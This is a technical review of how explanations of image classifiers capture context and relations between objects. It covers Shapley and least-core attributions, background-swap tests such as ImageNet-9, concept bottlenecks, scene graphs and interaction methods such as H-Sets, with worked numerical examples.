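# Adding context and relations to explanations of image models

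## What explanations of image models show, and what context and relations add

An image classifier gives a picture a score for every label on a fixed list and predicts the label with the highest score. Today's classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and people can't tell from those numbers why one photograph was labelled "wolf" and another "husky". The field of explainable AI tries to give the reason in a form people can follow. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes two dominant kinds of explanation for image models. One marks the places in the picture that mattered to the prediction, and the other breaks the prediction down into concepts, which are features a person can name, such as "handle" or "striped".

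Both kinds of explanation usually leave out whether an object's surroundings mattered and how the objects in the picture were related to one another. Suppose a classifier gives the label "riding" to a photograph of a person on a horse in a field. Its score could depend on the presence of a person and a horse in any position, on the surroundings, because most of the riding pictures in its training set show grass, or on the person being on the horse. A classifier that relies on presence will also label a groom leading a horse "riding", and one that relies on the field will miss a mounted police officer in a city street. Predicting when the classifier will fail requires knowing which of these it relies on, or in what mixture.

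### Attribution maps and the masked-image game

An attribution map, or heatmap, colours each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the model's score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature, and distinguishes it from causal effect. Most methods compute these contributions relative to a chosen reference distribution of inputs. Inferring from them what would happen if somebody changed the picture requires further assumptions, which researchers rarely state.

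The most direct way to make a map is occlusion: cover one patch with grey, run the classifier again, record the change in its output, and move to the next patch. Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, leaves the image unchanged. It takes the gradient of the class score (how fast the score changes) at a late layer of the network and turns it into a coarse map of positions. The Shapley value addresses a weakness of occlusion, which is that the effect of hiding a patch depends on what else is visible. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who produced it.

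The players in this case are the regions of the picture. Write $N$ for the set of regions, $x$ for the picture, $f$ for the classifier and $y$ for the label under study. For any subset $S$ of the regions, $x_S$ is the picture with the regions in $S$ left visible and a fixed filler over everything else. The worth of the subset is

$$v(S) = [f(x_S)]_y,$$

the classifier's raw score for $y$ on that masked picture. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, set up the game this way and hold $y$ fixed throughout, even where the masked picture would get a different prediction. With $n$ regions in all, the Shapley value of region $i$ is

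$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

In words: start from a blank picture, uncover the regions one at a time in a random order, and note how much the score rises at the moment region $i$ appears. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$. With three regions, person ($P$), horse ($H$) and field ($F$), the person's value works out as

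$$\phi_P = \tfrac13[v(P)-v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac16[v(PH)-v(H)] + \tfrac16[v(PF)-v(F)] + \tfrac13[v(PHF)-v(HF)].$$

This formula is the only one that meets four conditions, which *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) sets out. The credits add up to the difference between the model's output for the full picture and its output for the blank one. Two regions that always make the same difference get equal credit, and a region that never makes a difference gets none. When one game is the sum of two others, each region's credit is the sum of its credits in those two. The same paper applies the formula to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The players are then the words of the question and the patches of the image.

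Shapley values can't be calculated exactly for most images. A grid of 14 by 14 patches has 196 players and about $10^{59}$ subsets, so practical methods work from a sample. KernelSHAP, the best known, uses weighted least squares to fit a simple additive model to the scores of sampled subsets, and takes the model's coefficients as the Shapley values. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes the approach as attractive because it accounts for how a region's importance may depend on which other regions are present. But the formula averages over those differences, so the map gives the horse a single number that doesn't show how its contribution varied with the other regions present.

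### One heatmap, three classifiers

If the map for the riding photograph is bright over the person and the horse and dark over the field, that alone does not show that the classifier detected riding.

Suppose one classifier responds to a person and a horse anywhere in the picture, and another responds only to a person on a horse. In the masked-image game on this photograph, both score high when the person and horse are visible, since the person is on the horse, and both score low when either is hidden. The two classifiers therefore have the same $v(S)$ for every $S$, and so the same value for anything calculated from $v$, including the Shapley value and the interaction scores that credit several regions jointly. They would disagree on a picture of the person beside the horse, but masking can't produce one because it only removes parts of the image.

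A dark field is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier may still depend on it. If the field contributes as much in total as the horse but covers ten times the area, each of its pixels gets a tenth of the colour. Treating the field as a single region fixes this, but its contributions can also cancel out. Nagarajan and colleagues study features that lower a label's score when added to an otherwise complete picture. In controlled experiments and on natural photographs, they observed that the average contribution of such a feature falls almost in a straight line as more of the picture becomes visible. A field that raises the "riding" score when little else is visible, but lowers it once the horse is in view, can average out near zero even though the classifier depends on it.

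Heatmaps can fail to show even simple logical relations. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested heatmap methods on artificial data whose classes follow from logical gates such as AND and OR, so the information needed for the right answer is known in advance. None of the methods captured all of it in every scenario, and some class information was in the ordering of the scores, so a reader who looks only for high values will miss it. The Shapley value shows why this is hard to avoid. If one classifier requires both a person and a horse, and another accepts either, each region of a photograph with both gets half the credit under both classifiers.

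Early heatmaps for relations already had this problem. Haldekar and Ganesan (2017), in *Identifying Spatial Relations in Images using Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a small network to name the spatial relation in composite pictures of two objects, then made heatmaps by sliding a grey mask over each picture in steps of 16 pixels. For a sofa beside a lamp, the map highlighted the lamp. For a television above a sofa, it highlighted the television and the gap between the two. They took this as a sign that the network tracks relative position, and the highlighted gap gives some support for that. But the maps came from training pictures, on which the network was right every time, while its accuracy on new objects and backgrounds was 69%. The map could also highlight the lamp if the network had learned which answer usually goes with that lamp.

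Baldassarre, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-based Weakly-supervised Learning of Visual Relations with Graph Networks*, trained an ordinary convolutional network to name the predicates in a photograph (relation words such as "wear" and "above"). For a picture annotated "person wear jacket" and "person above snowboard", the Grad-CAM map showed roughly which area mattered, but they found it hard to pick out a distinct subject and object from it. This impression comes from a few pictures and an old network, and they did not measure it. To make the subject and object distinct, they replaced the pixels with a graph of detected objects, linked every pair, and attributed the prediction to objects and links.

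That recovered pairs but not their order, so "person hold pencil" and "pencil hold person" could score equally well. They fixed the direction by adding counts of which categories usually stand on which side of a predicate, so the direction came from these counts rather than from the image. On one standard dataset, this doubled the share of annotated relations among the fifty top-ranked guesses, from 5.3% to 10.6%.

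Ordinary photographs are full of such statistics. *Neural Motifs* (Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues, 2017) analysed Visual Genome, a collection of about 100,000 images in which people had labelled the objects and relations. Guessing the most frequent relation for two related objects, from their names alone, was correct 70% of the time, and the correct relation was among the five most frequent 97% of the time. A model can therefore do well at predicting relations by recognising objects. This still distorts how researchers rank relation predictors. *RelateAnything* (2026) reports that object labels inflate the ranking metric and that the advantage does not transfer. The same paper describes a predictor that hardly uses object identity. Removing the path from identity to relation reduced its overall accuracy by about 0.1%, so a model can predict relations from how objects are arranged when its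 builders design it to. High accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show whether a given off-the-shelf classifier does so.

### Concept scores

A more familiar shortcoming of heatmaps is that they mark a place in the image, and people have to guess which feature of that place the model used. If a heatmap highlights a horse, the model may have used its outline, its colour or its saddle. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this as the difference between "where" and "what". Concept methods score features that people can name. Some look for these concepts inside a trained network. A concept bottleneck instead builds them into the classifier, which first computes a score for each concept and then predicts the label from those scores alone. In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) write that heatmaps give the "where", concept methods the "what", and bottlenecks the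 "what" and the "how much".

That list does not include the relations between the things in an image. Strict bottlenecks, as described in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), can miss these relations because each concept is a yes or a no, and the prediction depends on the image only through those answers. If the concepts are "person", "horse" and "field", an image of someone riding a horse in a field and an image of someone standing beside it produce the same three answers, so no setting of the final layer can tell them apart. Adding "person on horse" as a concept solves this, but somebody has to think of it beforehand. In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) argue for including relations with the example of teapots and vases, which may share a handle, a spout and painted flowers, so that the difference lies in where the parts sit.

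Concept scores also pick up an object's surroundings. *Probing the Probes* (2025) traced concept scores back to the image and found that the score for "building" drew heavily on the upper left corner. The suspected reason is that this corner often shows sky. If so, an explanation that lists "building" as the decisive concept could reflect an outdoor setting rather than the building itself.

### Four meanings of "relation"

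Several groups of researchers say they have added relations to explanations, and they do not all mean the same thing.

A *relation in the image* is a fact about two or more things, such as the person being on the horse, that does not follow from which things are present. This is the ordinary meaning of "relation" and the one that fits the riding example.

An *interaction in the output* is a property of the model's score. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) define a group of features as interacting if the score cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the group. By this definition, person and horse can interact strongly even in a classifier that ignores their positions, because a score that depends on whether both are present together cannot be written as such a sum.

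A *dependency inside the model* links internal features. Hossain and colleagues connect every concept in their classifier to every other, and the network learns how much each concept draws on the others. A strong link between "horse" and "field" means that the model mixes the two features before it decides. The link does not show that a horse is standing in a field, and it exists even for pictures without a horse.

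A *taxonomic link* holds between concepts in general, as in "a wheel is part of a bicycle" or "a horse is an animal". Such links are true of every photograph, so they cannot distinguish the rider from the groom. The literature does not always separate them from other kinds of link. For example, a table in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) groups classifiers built on concept hierarchies with classifiers built on relational graphs, under the heading "structured".

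| Line of research | What "relation" means in it |
|---|---|
| Context attribution | None of the four; it measures dependence on the surroundings as a whole |
| Interaction attribution, as in Mehrotra and colleagues | Interaction in the output |
| Rules over parts and positions, as in Finzel and colleagues | Relation in the image, with taxonomic links as background |
| Concept-graph classifiers, as in Hossain and colleagues | Dependency inside the model |
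| Scene-graph counterfactuals | Relation in the image, with taxonomic links setting the price of each change |
| Edits that change only a relation | Relation in the image |
| Search for relational computation | Relation in the image, traced to dependencies inside the model |

### What the model relies on and what the scene contains

A scene graph is the usual way to record the relations in an image. Zellers and colleagues define it as boxes drawn on the picture, an object label for each box, and relationships that each run from one labelled box to another. The riding photograph would give the triples (person, on, horse) and (horse, in, field). *A Comprehensive Survey of Scene Graphs* (Chang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) adds attributes to the objects, such as colour and pose. The direction of a link matters, because (horse, on, person) would mean that the horse is on top of the person. Activities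 are scarce in the available data. In Visual Genome, half of the annotated relations are geometric ("above", "behind"), about 41% are possessive ("has", "wearing"), and under 9% are of the kind that includes "carrying" and "eating".

This definition does not refer to a classifier, so even a perfect scene graph of the photograph does not show whether the "riding" score depended on any of its links. Two devices common in this research have the same limitation.

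A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that researchers fit to imitate the outputs of the model they want to explain. Finzel and colleagues use logical rules as the surrogate. If every training picture with a person and a horse shows a rider, the rules "person and horse" and "person on horse" imitate the classifier equally well, so researchers cannot choose between them by comparing outputs.

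The other is the counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, look for a region of one picture that pushes the classifier towards a different label when pasted into another picture. Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Your Data*, instead retrieve a second photograph that has a different predicted label and whose scene graph can be reached from the first photograph's with the fewest and smallest changes.

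Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model's output depends on. Usefulness is how much the explanation improves what a person can do, such as predicting the model's output or finding its faults. An explanation can easily have one without the other. A complete list of $v(S)$ for every subset would be faithful about masking, but nobody could use it. Goyal and colleagues found that people learned to tell bird species apart better with counterfactual explanations than from examples alone, but a good field guide could also help people do this without involving a model. Dimitriou and colleagues tested understanding of the model more directly by asking people to predict the classifier's output, which they could do even from graphs and edits without the pictures. Still, if riders nearly always appear in fields, a person can predict "riding" correctly for the wrong reason, just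 as the classifier can.

Every method therefore raises two questions. The first is whether people can use it on ordinary photographs and current models, given that many of the strongest models are closed to outsiders and few photographs come with a scene graph. The second is whether it shows what the model relies on or only what the scene contains. A method can do well on the first and poorly on the second. The retrieval method of Dimitriou and colleagues needs only the classifier's predicted labels, so it works on a closed model for any collection of pictures with graphs. But when it returns a photograph of a person beside a horse and lists the change from "on" to "beside", the two photographs also differ in the light, the horse, the grass and everything else the graph leaves out.

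## Measuring how much a prediction depends on an object's surroundings

The most direct way to test whether a classifier depends on the background is to change the background. Researchers cut the object out of its photograph, paste it onto another scene, run the classifier again and record how much the score or accuracy changes. Unlike masking, swapping the background can produce an image the classifier might be given in practice, such as a horse on a street.

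### Background swaps from 2020 to 2026

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-9, still a standard test, in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted photographs from the ImageNet collection into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle, cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class, so a dog appears in a setting typical of dogs. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a photograph of a random class. The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

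| Network | Original photographs (%) | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, 2020 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes, 2020 | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| CLIP-style encoder, 2026 | 95.98 | 89.41 | 77.31 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP encoder, 2026 | 96.44 | 89.41 | 78.35 | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA encoder, 2026 | 96.96 | 91.01 | 79.75 | 11.26 |

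The first row shows why the comparison starts from Mixed-Same. This network, a common convolutional design, lost 14 points when the objects were pasted onto new backgrounds of the right class, probably in large part because of rough edges and other traces of the pasting. It lost only 6 more when the backgrounds were of the wrong class. Starting from the original photographs would have made the whole 20-point drop look like the effect of misleading backgrounds.

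Across the networks of 2020, the gap was 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone still named the class 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. They also searched for the worst background for each object and, for 87.5% of objects, found one that made the classifier predict the background's class, though this is a worst-case figure rather than an ordinary failure rate.

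The 2026 rows come from *LeVLJEPA*, in which Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of training an image encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns a picture into numbers. They fitted a simple classifier for the nine classes on top of each encoder, so the fairer comparison is with the second row. By that comparison, the gap has shrunk only from about 14 points to 11 or 12 in six years. They describe their own encoder as the least sensitive to background, but they measured the drop in accuracy from the original photographs, which includes the damage from pasting. Measured by the background gap, SigLIP does better by a fifth of a point. All three encoders are small by current standards, so these figures may not carry over to the largest models.

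Better classifiers seem to rely on the background less. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) tested 40 ImageNet classifiers on eight kinds of object pasted onto eight kinds of background. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds, then tested it on the other half with new photographs. The second half's mean accuracy was 50.3% over random pairings, 43.7% on the hardest and 57.7% on the easiest, though every pairing used the same cut-outs and backgrounds. The hardest pairing lowered accuracy most for the weakest classifiers. It lowered accuracy by 7.2 points for classifiers trained on ImageNet alone and by 4.6 for the few with further training data.

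Li's worst case also shows how hard it is to interpret a drop. Airplanes in front of buildings produced the largest drop, even though buildings appear in 37% of the airplane photographs in the collection Li used. The classifiers may rely on sky behind an airplane, or a busy façade may make the airplane's outline harder to detect, and a background swap measures both effects together.

Vision-language models answer questions, so they need different tests. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) kept the same photograph but changed the object in the question, for instance from a baseball bat on a baseball field to a vehicle that was also there. The F1 scores of GPT-5 and three open models, which combine precision and recall, fell from between 96 and 100 to about 60. The comparison used only 50 questions. The new object may also be smaller or half hidden, which probably explains some of the fall.

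Mohammad and Younis (2026) use a cleaner design in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*. They keep the surroundings and erase the object by inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hole with plausible background. For example, they might erase the mouse from a desk with a keyboard and a monitor, then ask the model whether the edited picture contains a mouse and whether it contains an unrelated absent object, such as a giraffe. Reliance on context is the error rate on the first question minus the error rate on the second. General damage from the edit affects both error rates, so it should largely cancel. On two models they also made placebo edits, which changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. The best evidence that such edits measure a real property of the models is that reliance measured on 100 edited photographs predicted which of 18 models reported absent objects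 in unedited photographs, beyond what a general tendency to answer "yes" explained.

Accuracy can also miss part of the background's effect. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) let CLIP and SigLIP models decline to answer when the top label's lead over the runner-up was small. They set the threshold so that the models answered for about 80% of pictures of birds on land or water. The combination of bird and background with the lowest answer rate was 13 to 22 percentage points below average. Swapping the background behind the same bird changed the lead, so a background can affect whether a model answers even when the top label stays the same.

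### Sharing out credit by the least core

Swaps measure how much the background matters but don't divide the credit for one prediction among the regions of a picture. To do that, Nagarajan and colleagues keep the masked-image game but replace the Shapley value with the least core, another rule from game theory. They look for regions that lower the label's score in the full picture, which they call contextual distractors. In one of their examples, a classifier's "stove" score for a masked photograph of a stove drops from 9.0 to 7.8 when the fire is uncovered, but the Shapley value still gives the fire a credit of 3.6.

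Fire is a good hint when little of the stove is visible, and the Shapley value averages that in. Treat the distractor as one player, let $m$ be the number of other regions, and let $r_j$ be the average change in score when the distractor joins $j$ visible regions. Its Shapley value is then

$$\frac{r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_m}{m+1}.$$

The change in the full picture, $r_m$, has no more weight than any other term. Because all credits must add up to a fixed total, the stove loses any credit the fire gains.

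The least core starts from a different idea of fairness. If a set of regions $S$ scores $v(S)$ by itself, its members should receive about that much credit between them. Write $x_i$ for the credit of region $i$ and $x(S)$ for the total credit of the regions in $S$. The shortfall of $S$ is $v(S)-x(S)$, and the least core contains the credits that make the largest shortfall as small as possible:

$$\min_{x,\;\varepsilon\ge 0}\ \varepsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad x(N)=v(N),\qquad x(S)\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } S\subseteq N.$$

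Suppose, as an invented example, that a picture contains a person ($P$), a horse ($H$) and a field ($F$). Let the "riding" score be 0 for the blank picture, 2 for the person or the horse alone, 5 for the field alone, 7 for the field with either the person or the horse, 20 for the person and horse together, and 13 for the full picture. Adding the field raises the score by 5 unless the person and the horse are both visible, in which case it lowers the score by 7.

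The field's Shapley value is $(5+5-7)/3=1$. The person and the horse play identical parts, so they get 6 each.

Two constraints determine the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ for the least core. The field alone requires $x_F \ge 5-\varepsilon$. The person and horse together require $x_P+x_H\ge 20-\varepsilon$, and because all credits add up to 13, this means $x_F\le \varepsilon-7$. Both can hold only if $5-\varepsilon\le\varepsilon-7$, so the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 6. Then $x_F=-1$, and the person and horse share 14. The other constraints require only that each of them gets at least 2, so the least core contains every split from 2 and 12 to 12 and 2. Nagarajan and colleagues pick the credits with the smallest sum of squares, which gives the person and horse 7 each.

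| Visible regions | Score | Shapley credit | Shortfall | Least-core credit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (or horse) | 2 | 6 | −4 | 7 | −5 |
| Field | 5 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 6 |
| Person and horse | 20 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Field with person (or horse) | 7 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| All three | 13 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

The field's credit changes sign, which is the effect Nagarajan and colleagues want to capture. But this depends on the field lowering the score only when both the person and the horse are present. If the score for the field with either one alone were 1 instead of 7, the field's contributions would be 5 on its own, −1 with one other object and −7 with both. The contributions would then fall in equal steps, and both methods would give the field a credit of −1.

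The same algebra works with any number of regions. The constraints for the distractor alone and for everything except the distractor confine the distractor's least-core credit to a range centred on $(r_0+r_m)/2$ (taking the blank picture's score as 0). If the contributions fall linearly, that midpoint is also the Shapley value. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far the Shapley value exceeds the least-core credit, but for a linear decline this bound is never above zero. They report a nearly linear decline in their experiments, so the theorem probably explains little of the difference they measured.

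### What the experiments found

In the first of two tests, they trained classifiers on pictures of dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to every dog picture and 30% of the cat pictures. The marker raised the "cat" score when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when most of the cat was visible. The second test used Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people have judged whether the features a classifier uses belong to the main object. They searched it for natural distractors whose effect changed sign in the same way, and found 354 for a ResNet-50 and 108 for a vision transformer. For comparison, they took 200 other regions that affected the score.

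| Region | Network | Mean Shapley credit | Mean least-core credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red marker (per patch) | ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Red marker (per patch) | Vision transformer | 0.419 | −0.221 |
| Natural distractor (whole region) | ResNet-50 | 2.338 | 1.262 |
| Natural distractor (whole region) | Vision transformer | 2.177 | 1.645 |
| Comparison region (whole region) | ResNet-50 | 0.614 | 0.838 |
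| Comparison region (whole region) | Vision transformer | 1.810 | 1.959 |

The least core gives distractors less credit and comparison regions slightly more, so it doesn't simply shrink every region's credit. The natural distractors still get clearly positive credit on average, even though the researchers chose them because they lower the score in strong contexts. Someone reading the map would see them as weaker support for the prediction, with no warning that they can lower the score.

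Nagarajan and colleagues also compared the largest shortfall under several methods on 100 ImageNet pictures. It was 0.58 for the least core and between 0.69 and 0.70 for the Shapley value, Grad-CAM and its successor Grad-CAM++. The lower figure is expected because the least core minimises the largest shortfall by definition.

A simpler change, giving more weight to fuller pictures, has much the same effect without any optimisation. The weighted Banzhaf value is an average like the Shapley value, but the researcher chooses how much of the picture is usually visible. When Nagarajan and colleagues raised the chance that each of the other patches was visible from 20% to 80%, the marker's excess credit over the least core in the vision transformer fell from 1.74 to −0.09.

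The sampling is another weakness. The marker pictures have 64 patches, which makes about $10^{19}$ coalitions, and the researchers sampled 6,400 of them by including each patch with probability one half. The argument for the least core depends on one coalition, the full picture without the distractor, which this sampling will almost never draw.

The same three researchers, Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, measured the harm from sampling in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026), using artificial games with known distractors. With every coalition included, the smallest-squares version of the least core identified the distractors perfectly (average precision 1.00, against 0.79 for the Shapley value). With a tenth of the coalitions, it dropped to 0.88 and the Shapley value to 0.55. The least core still did better, but a tenth of all coalitions is a far larger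 share than 6,400 out of $10^{19}$. Results also depend on which member of the least core the software returns. With no rule for choosing one, average precision was 0.83 even with every coalition included.

### When a stable attribution misleads

"Stable" here means only that no coalition within a single picture has a large shortfall. The map may still change when somebody changes the background. If the classifier ignores the background, its explanation should too, but if the classifier uses the background, a map that never changes hides a dependence the reader needs to know about.

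In the riding example, the field alone scores higher than the person or the horse alone, so it could decide the label in a foggy photograph where the rider is barely visible. A credit of −1 doesn't show this, and a credit of +1 doesn't show that the field lowers the score by 7 points in the clear photograph. Reporting both effects, +5 on a blank picture and −7 in the full one, would be more informative than either credit. This requires running the classifier on four inputs: the blank picture, the field alone, everything except the field, and the full picture.

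*DECAF* (You, 2026) goes further by taking two pictures with the same object and different backgrounds, sharpening both step by step from the same blur, and recording the difference in score at each step. If the final difference is substantial, earlier differences with the same sign count as evidence and those with the opposite sign as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, all earlier differences count as fragility. *DECAF* tested 72 models on ImageNet-9, matching cases in which the total response was nearly the same but the models behaved differently. The largest of the three components fitted the observed behaviour in 96% of these cases, against 35% for the total alone. An ordinary background swap is enough to test whether a model relies on the background, since the final difference did slightly better than the evidence component on that question. This is partly because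 *DECAF* defined reliance by how the final prediction changed.

### Legitimate context and shortcuts

A model can be right to rely on an object's surroundings. A small grey blur beside a keyboard is probably a mouse, and a person would also use the keyboard to identify it. Xiao and colleagues found that about 35% of their test pictures needed the background for a correct answer. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of basic abilities in vision-language models, found that removing the background helps when the object is clear, but that the background gives useful hints when the object is masked. Blurring the background worked best overall.

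Li, Ling and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the evidence. When the object's own pixels are ambiguous, the prediction depends on what usually appears in such a scene. This is reasonable in typical scenes but causes errors in unusual ones, such as a train in an office. Context is therefore a shortcut when it overrides clear evidence from the object, or when its link with the label will not hold where people use the model.

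An explanation can show whether the context overrides the object, but a single heatmap of the keyboard picture can't. The reader needs the "mouse" score under several conditions:

- a sharp mouse on the desk and the same mouse on grass;
- a blurred mouse on the desk and the same blurred mouse on grass;
- the desk with the mouse erased.

If the model uses context sensibly, the sharp mouse scores high on both the desk and the grass, the desk raises the score only for the blurred mouse, and the score is low once the mouse is removed. If the model fails to recognize the sharp mouse on grass, or still predicts "mouse" for the empty desk, it is relying on the desk instead of the mouse.

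Analyzing a model alone cannot show whether the link between an object and its context will hold in a new setting. Mohammad and Younis predict a model's error in a new setting by multiplying its reliance on context by the share of questions on which the context misleads, then adding the result to its ordinary error. With a reliance of 0.3, context that misleads on 2% of questions adds 0.6 percentage points of error, and context that misleads on 80% adds 24, so the same model can be fine in one setting and unusable in another. In preregistered tests, choosing models by this formula lowered the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on two photograph collections but, contrary to their prediction, did not help on a third. A useful explanation would therefore identify the piece of context, give its effect when the object is clear and when it is unclear, and include how often the context and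 object appeared together in the training data. Readers could then compare that frequency with how often they appear together where the model will be used.

### Using these methods on ordinary photographs

Cutting out objects used to be the bottleneck. Xiao and colleagues started from hand-drawn boxes and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. Nagarajan and colleagues instead locate regions from a text description with Grounding DINO, an object detector, and refine the outline with the segmentation model SAM. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) warns against the shortcut of using the classifier's own attention to mark the object, because attention often highlights the background when object and background tend to appear together, which is the case under study.

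Filling the hole is riskier because a learned inpainting model may have picked up the same associations as the classifier, and could fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting for this reason. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates detecting, filling and recombining to train better classifiers, but its placements can be unrealistic. If a bus floats in the clouds, the score may drop because the picture is absurd.

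Controls catch some of this. Li pastes each object back into its own photograph and sets aside any classifier whose number of correct answers, out of 800, changes by more than 8. On the new photographs, 6 of the 20 held-out classifiers failed this check, so it is worth running. Softening the edges of the cut-outs changed the measured drop by only 0.3 points.

Masking has no equally simple control. You compared two ways of revealing the same pair of pictures. Revealing them region by region raised the total response by about 80% and more than quadrupled fragility compared with sharpening the whole image, while evidence barely changed. Rankings of the models by total response hardly agreed between the two methods (correlations of 0.17 and 0.26). Shapley and least-core credits also come from partly covered pictures, so how the pictures are covered probably affects them too.

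The methods differ even more in how much computation they need. A swap with a pasted-back control takes a few runs per picture and needs only the predicted label, so it works on closed models. You's method takes 18 runs in its nine-step form and needs a score. The least-core experiments took about 6,400 runs per picture, plus the optimisation, and needed the raw score for the label. Exact solutions quickly become impractical as the number of players grows. The nucleolus is a stricter version of the least core that also minimises the second-largest shortfall, then the third, and so on. For games with 16 players, Kera and colleagues needed 36 minutes on average to find it, excluding the half of the runs that hit a one-hour limit. Their own approximation took about 5 seconds, but it still needs the score of every coalition, and each extra region doubles the number of coalitions.

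The controlled swap is currently the best method for most purposes. The least core is practical only for a small number of regions, such as the object's main parts and two or three things around it. Ten regions produce 1,024 masked pictures, which is few enough to score them all without sampling.

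## Attributing a prediction to groups of regions that act together

Once researchers have scored every combination of a few regions, they can calculate a credit for each region and also how much two regions contribute only when both are present.

### The joint part of a score

Suppose a classifier gives the blank picture a "riding" score of 0, the person alone 1, the horse alone 2, and the two together 6. If the person and the horse contributed separately, the two together would score 3. The remaining 3 belongs to the pair. Game theorists call this joint part the Harsanyi dividend. For any group of regions $T$ it is

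$$d(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S),$$

where $v(S)$ is the score with only the regions in $S$ visible, as in the masked-image game. For the pair this gives $6-1-2+0=3$. In larger groups, the alternating signs remove whatever the smaller groups already account for.

Mehrotra and colleagues define an interaction as non-additivity, which the dividend tests for. If the score is a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the group, the terms of the formula cancel in pairs and the dividend is zero.

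Dividends also distinguish cases that credits for single regions do not. The classifier that requires both a person and a horse has the same Shapley values as the one that accepts either, but if a "yes" scores 1, the pair's dividend is +1 for the first classifier and −1 for the second. In the least-core example, the field's own dividend is 5 and the dividend of the person, horse and field together is −12, so the dividends show both the helpful and the harmful effects of the field.

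A dividend still does not show that the classifier uses how the person and the horse are arranged. Testing this requires moving the person from the horse's back to its side and scoring the new picture with the classifier.

| Picture | Person alone | Horse alone | Both | Joint part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the horse | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Person beside the horse, if the classifier ignores arrangement | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
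| Person beside the horse, if the classifier uses arrangement | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

If the joint part stays at 3, it reflects co-occurrence. If it falls to 0.5, arrangement accounts for 2.5 of the original 3. This assumes that the person and the horse each score the same alone in both pictures, but in real photographs they may not, because a rider and a standing person have different postures. All four scores therefore need to be measured again after the move.

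Comparing ordinary photographs is a poor substitute for moving the objects in them. *Stranger Things* (2026) took pairs of objects from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and measured how fixed each pair's usual arrangement is. A rider, for example, is nearly always above the horse. It then tested whether a classifier built on DINOv3, an image encoder, recognised an object more often when the object and its neighbour have one dominant arrangement. It found no measurable effect beyond that of co-occurrence, and the sign of the correlation differed between the two versions of the test. But the fixedness of a pair's arrangement correlates with how strongly the two objects co-occur, so the sample could not separate the two influences. The study also compared different pairs of objects, so it doesn't show what happens when the arrangement of the same pair changes.

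### H-Sets, step by step

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and far more larger groups. H-Sets, the method of Mehrotra and colleagues, avoids testing them all by growing a few groups outwards from important pixels:

1. The segmentation model SAM (Segment Anything) divides the picture into masks. Integrated Gradients, a heatmap method that adds up the gradient of the score on the way from a blank picture to the real one, ranks the pixels. The highest-ranked pixel inside a mask becomes the seed.
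2. The software computes the seed's row of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$. Each entry gives how much a small change in one pixel alters the score's sensitivity to the other. In an additive function, the entries for different pixels are all zero.
3. Pixels whose entry exceeds 0.5 join the seed's group. The search then repeats from the new members until no more pixels qualify or the group reaches 2,000 members (3,000 for pictures of birds).
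4. The software sets aside the masks that contain the seed and starts again from the best remaining pixel, up to five groups.
5. Each group gets a score from integrated directional gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes when all the pixels in a set change together.

Step 2 needs a workaround because many image networks consist of piecewise linear units, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore replace the units' derivative with a smooth approximation.

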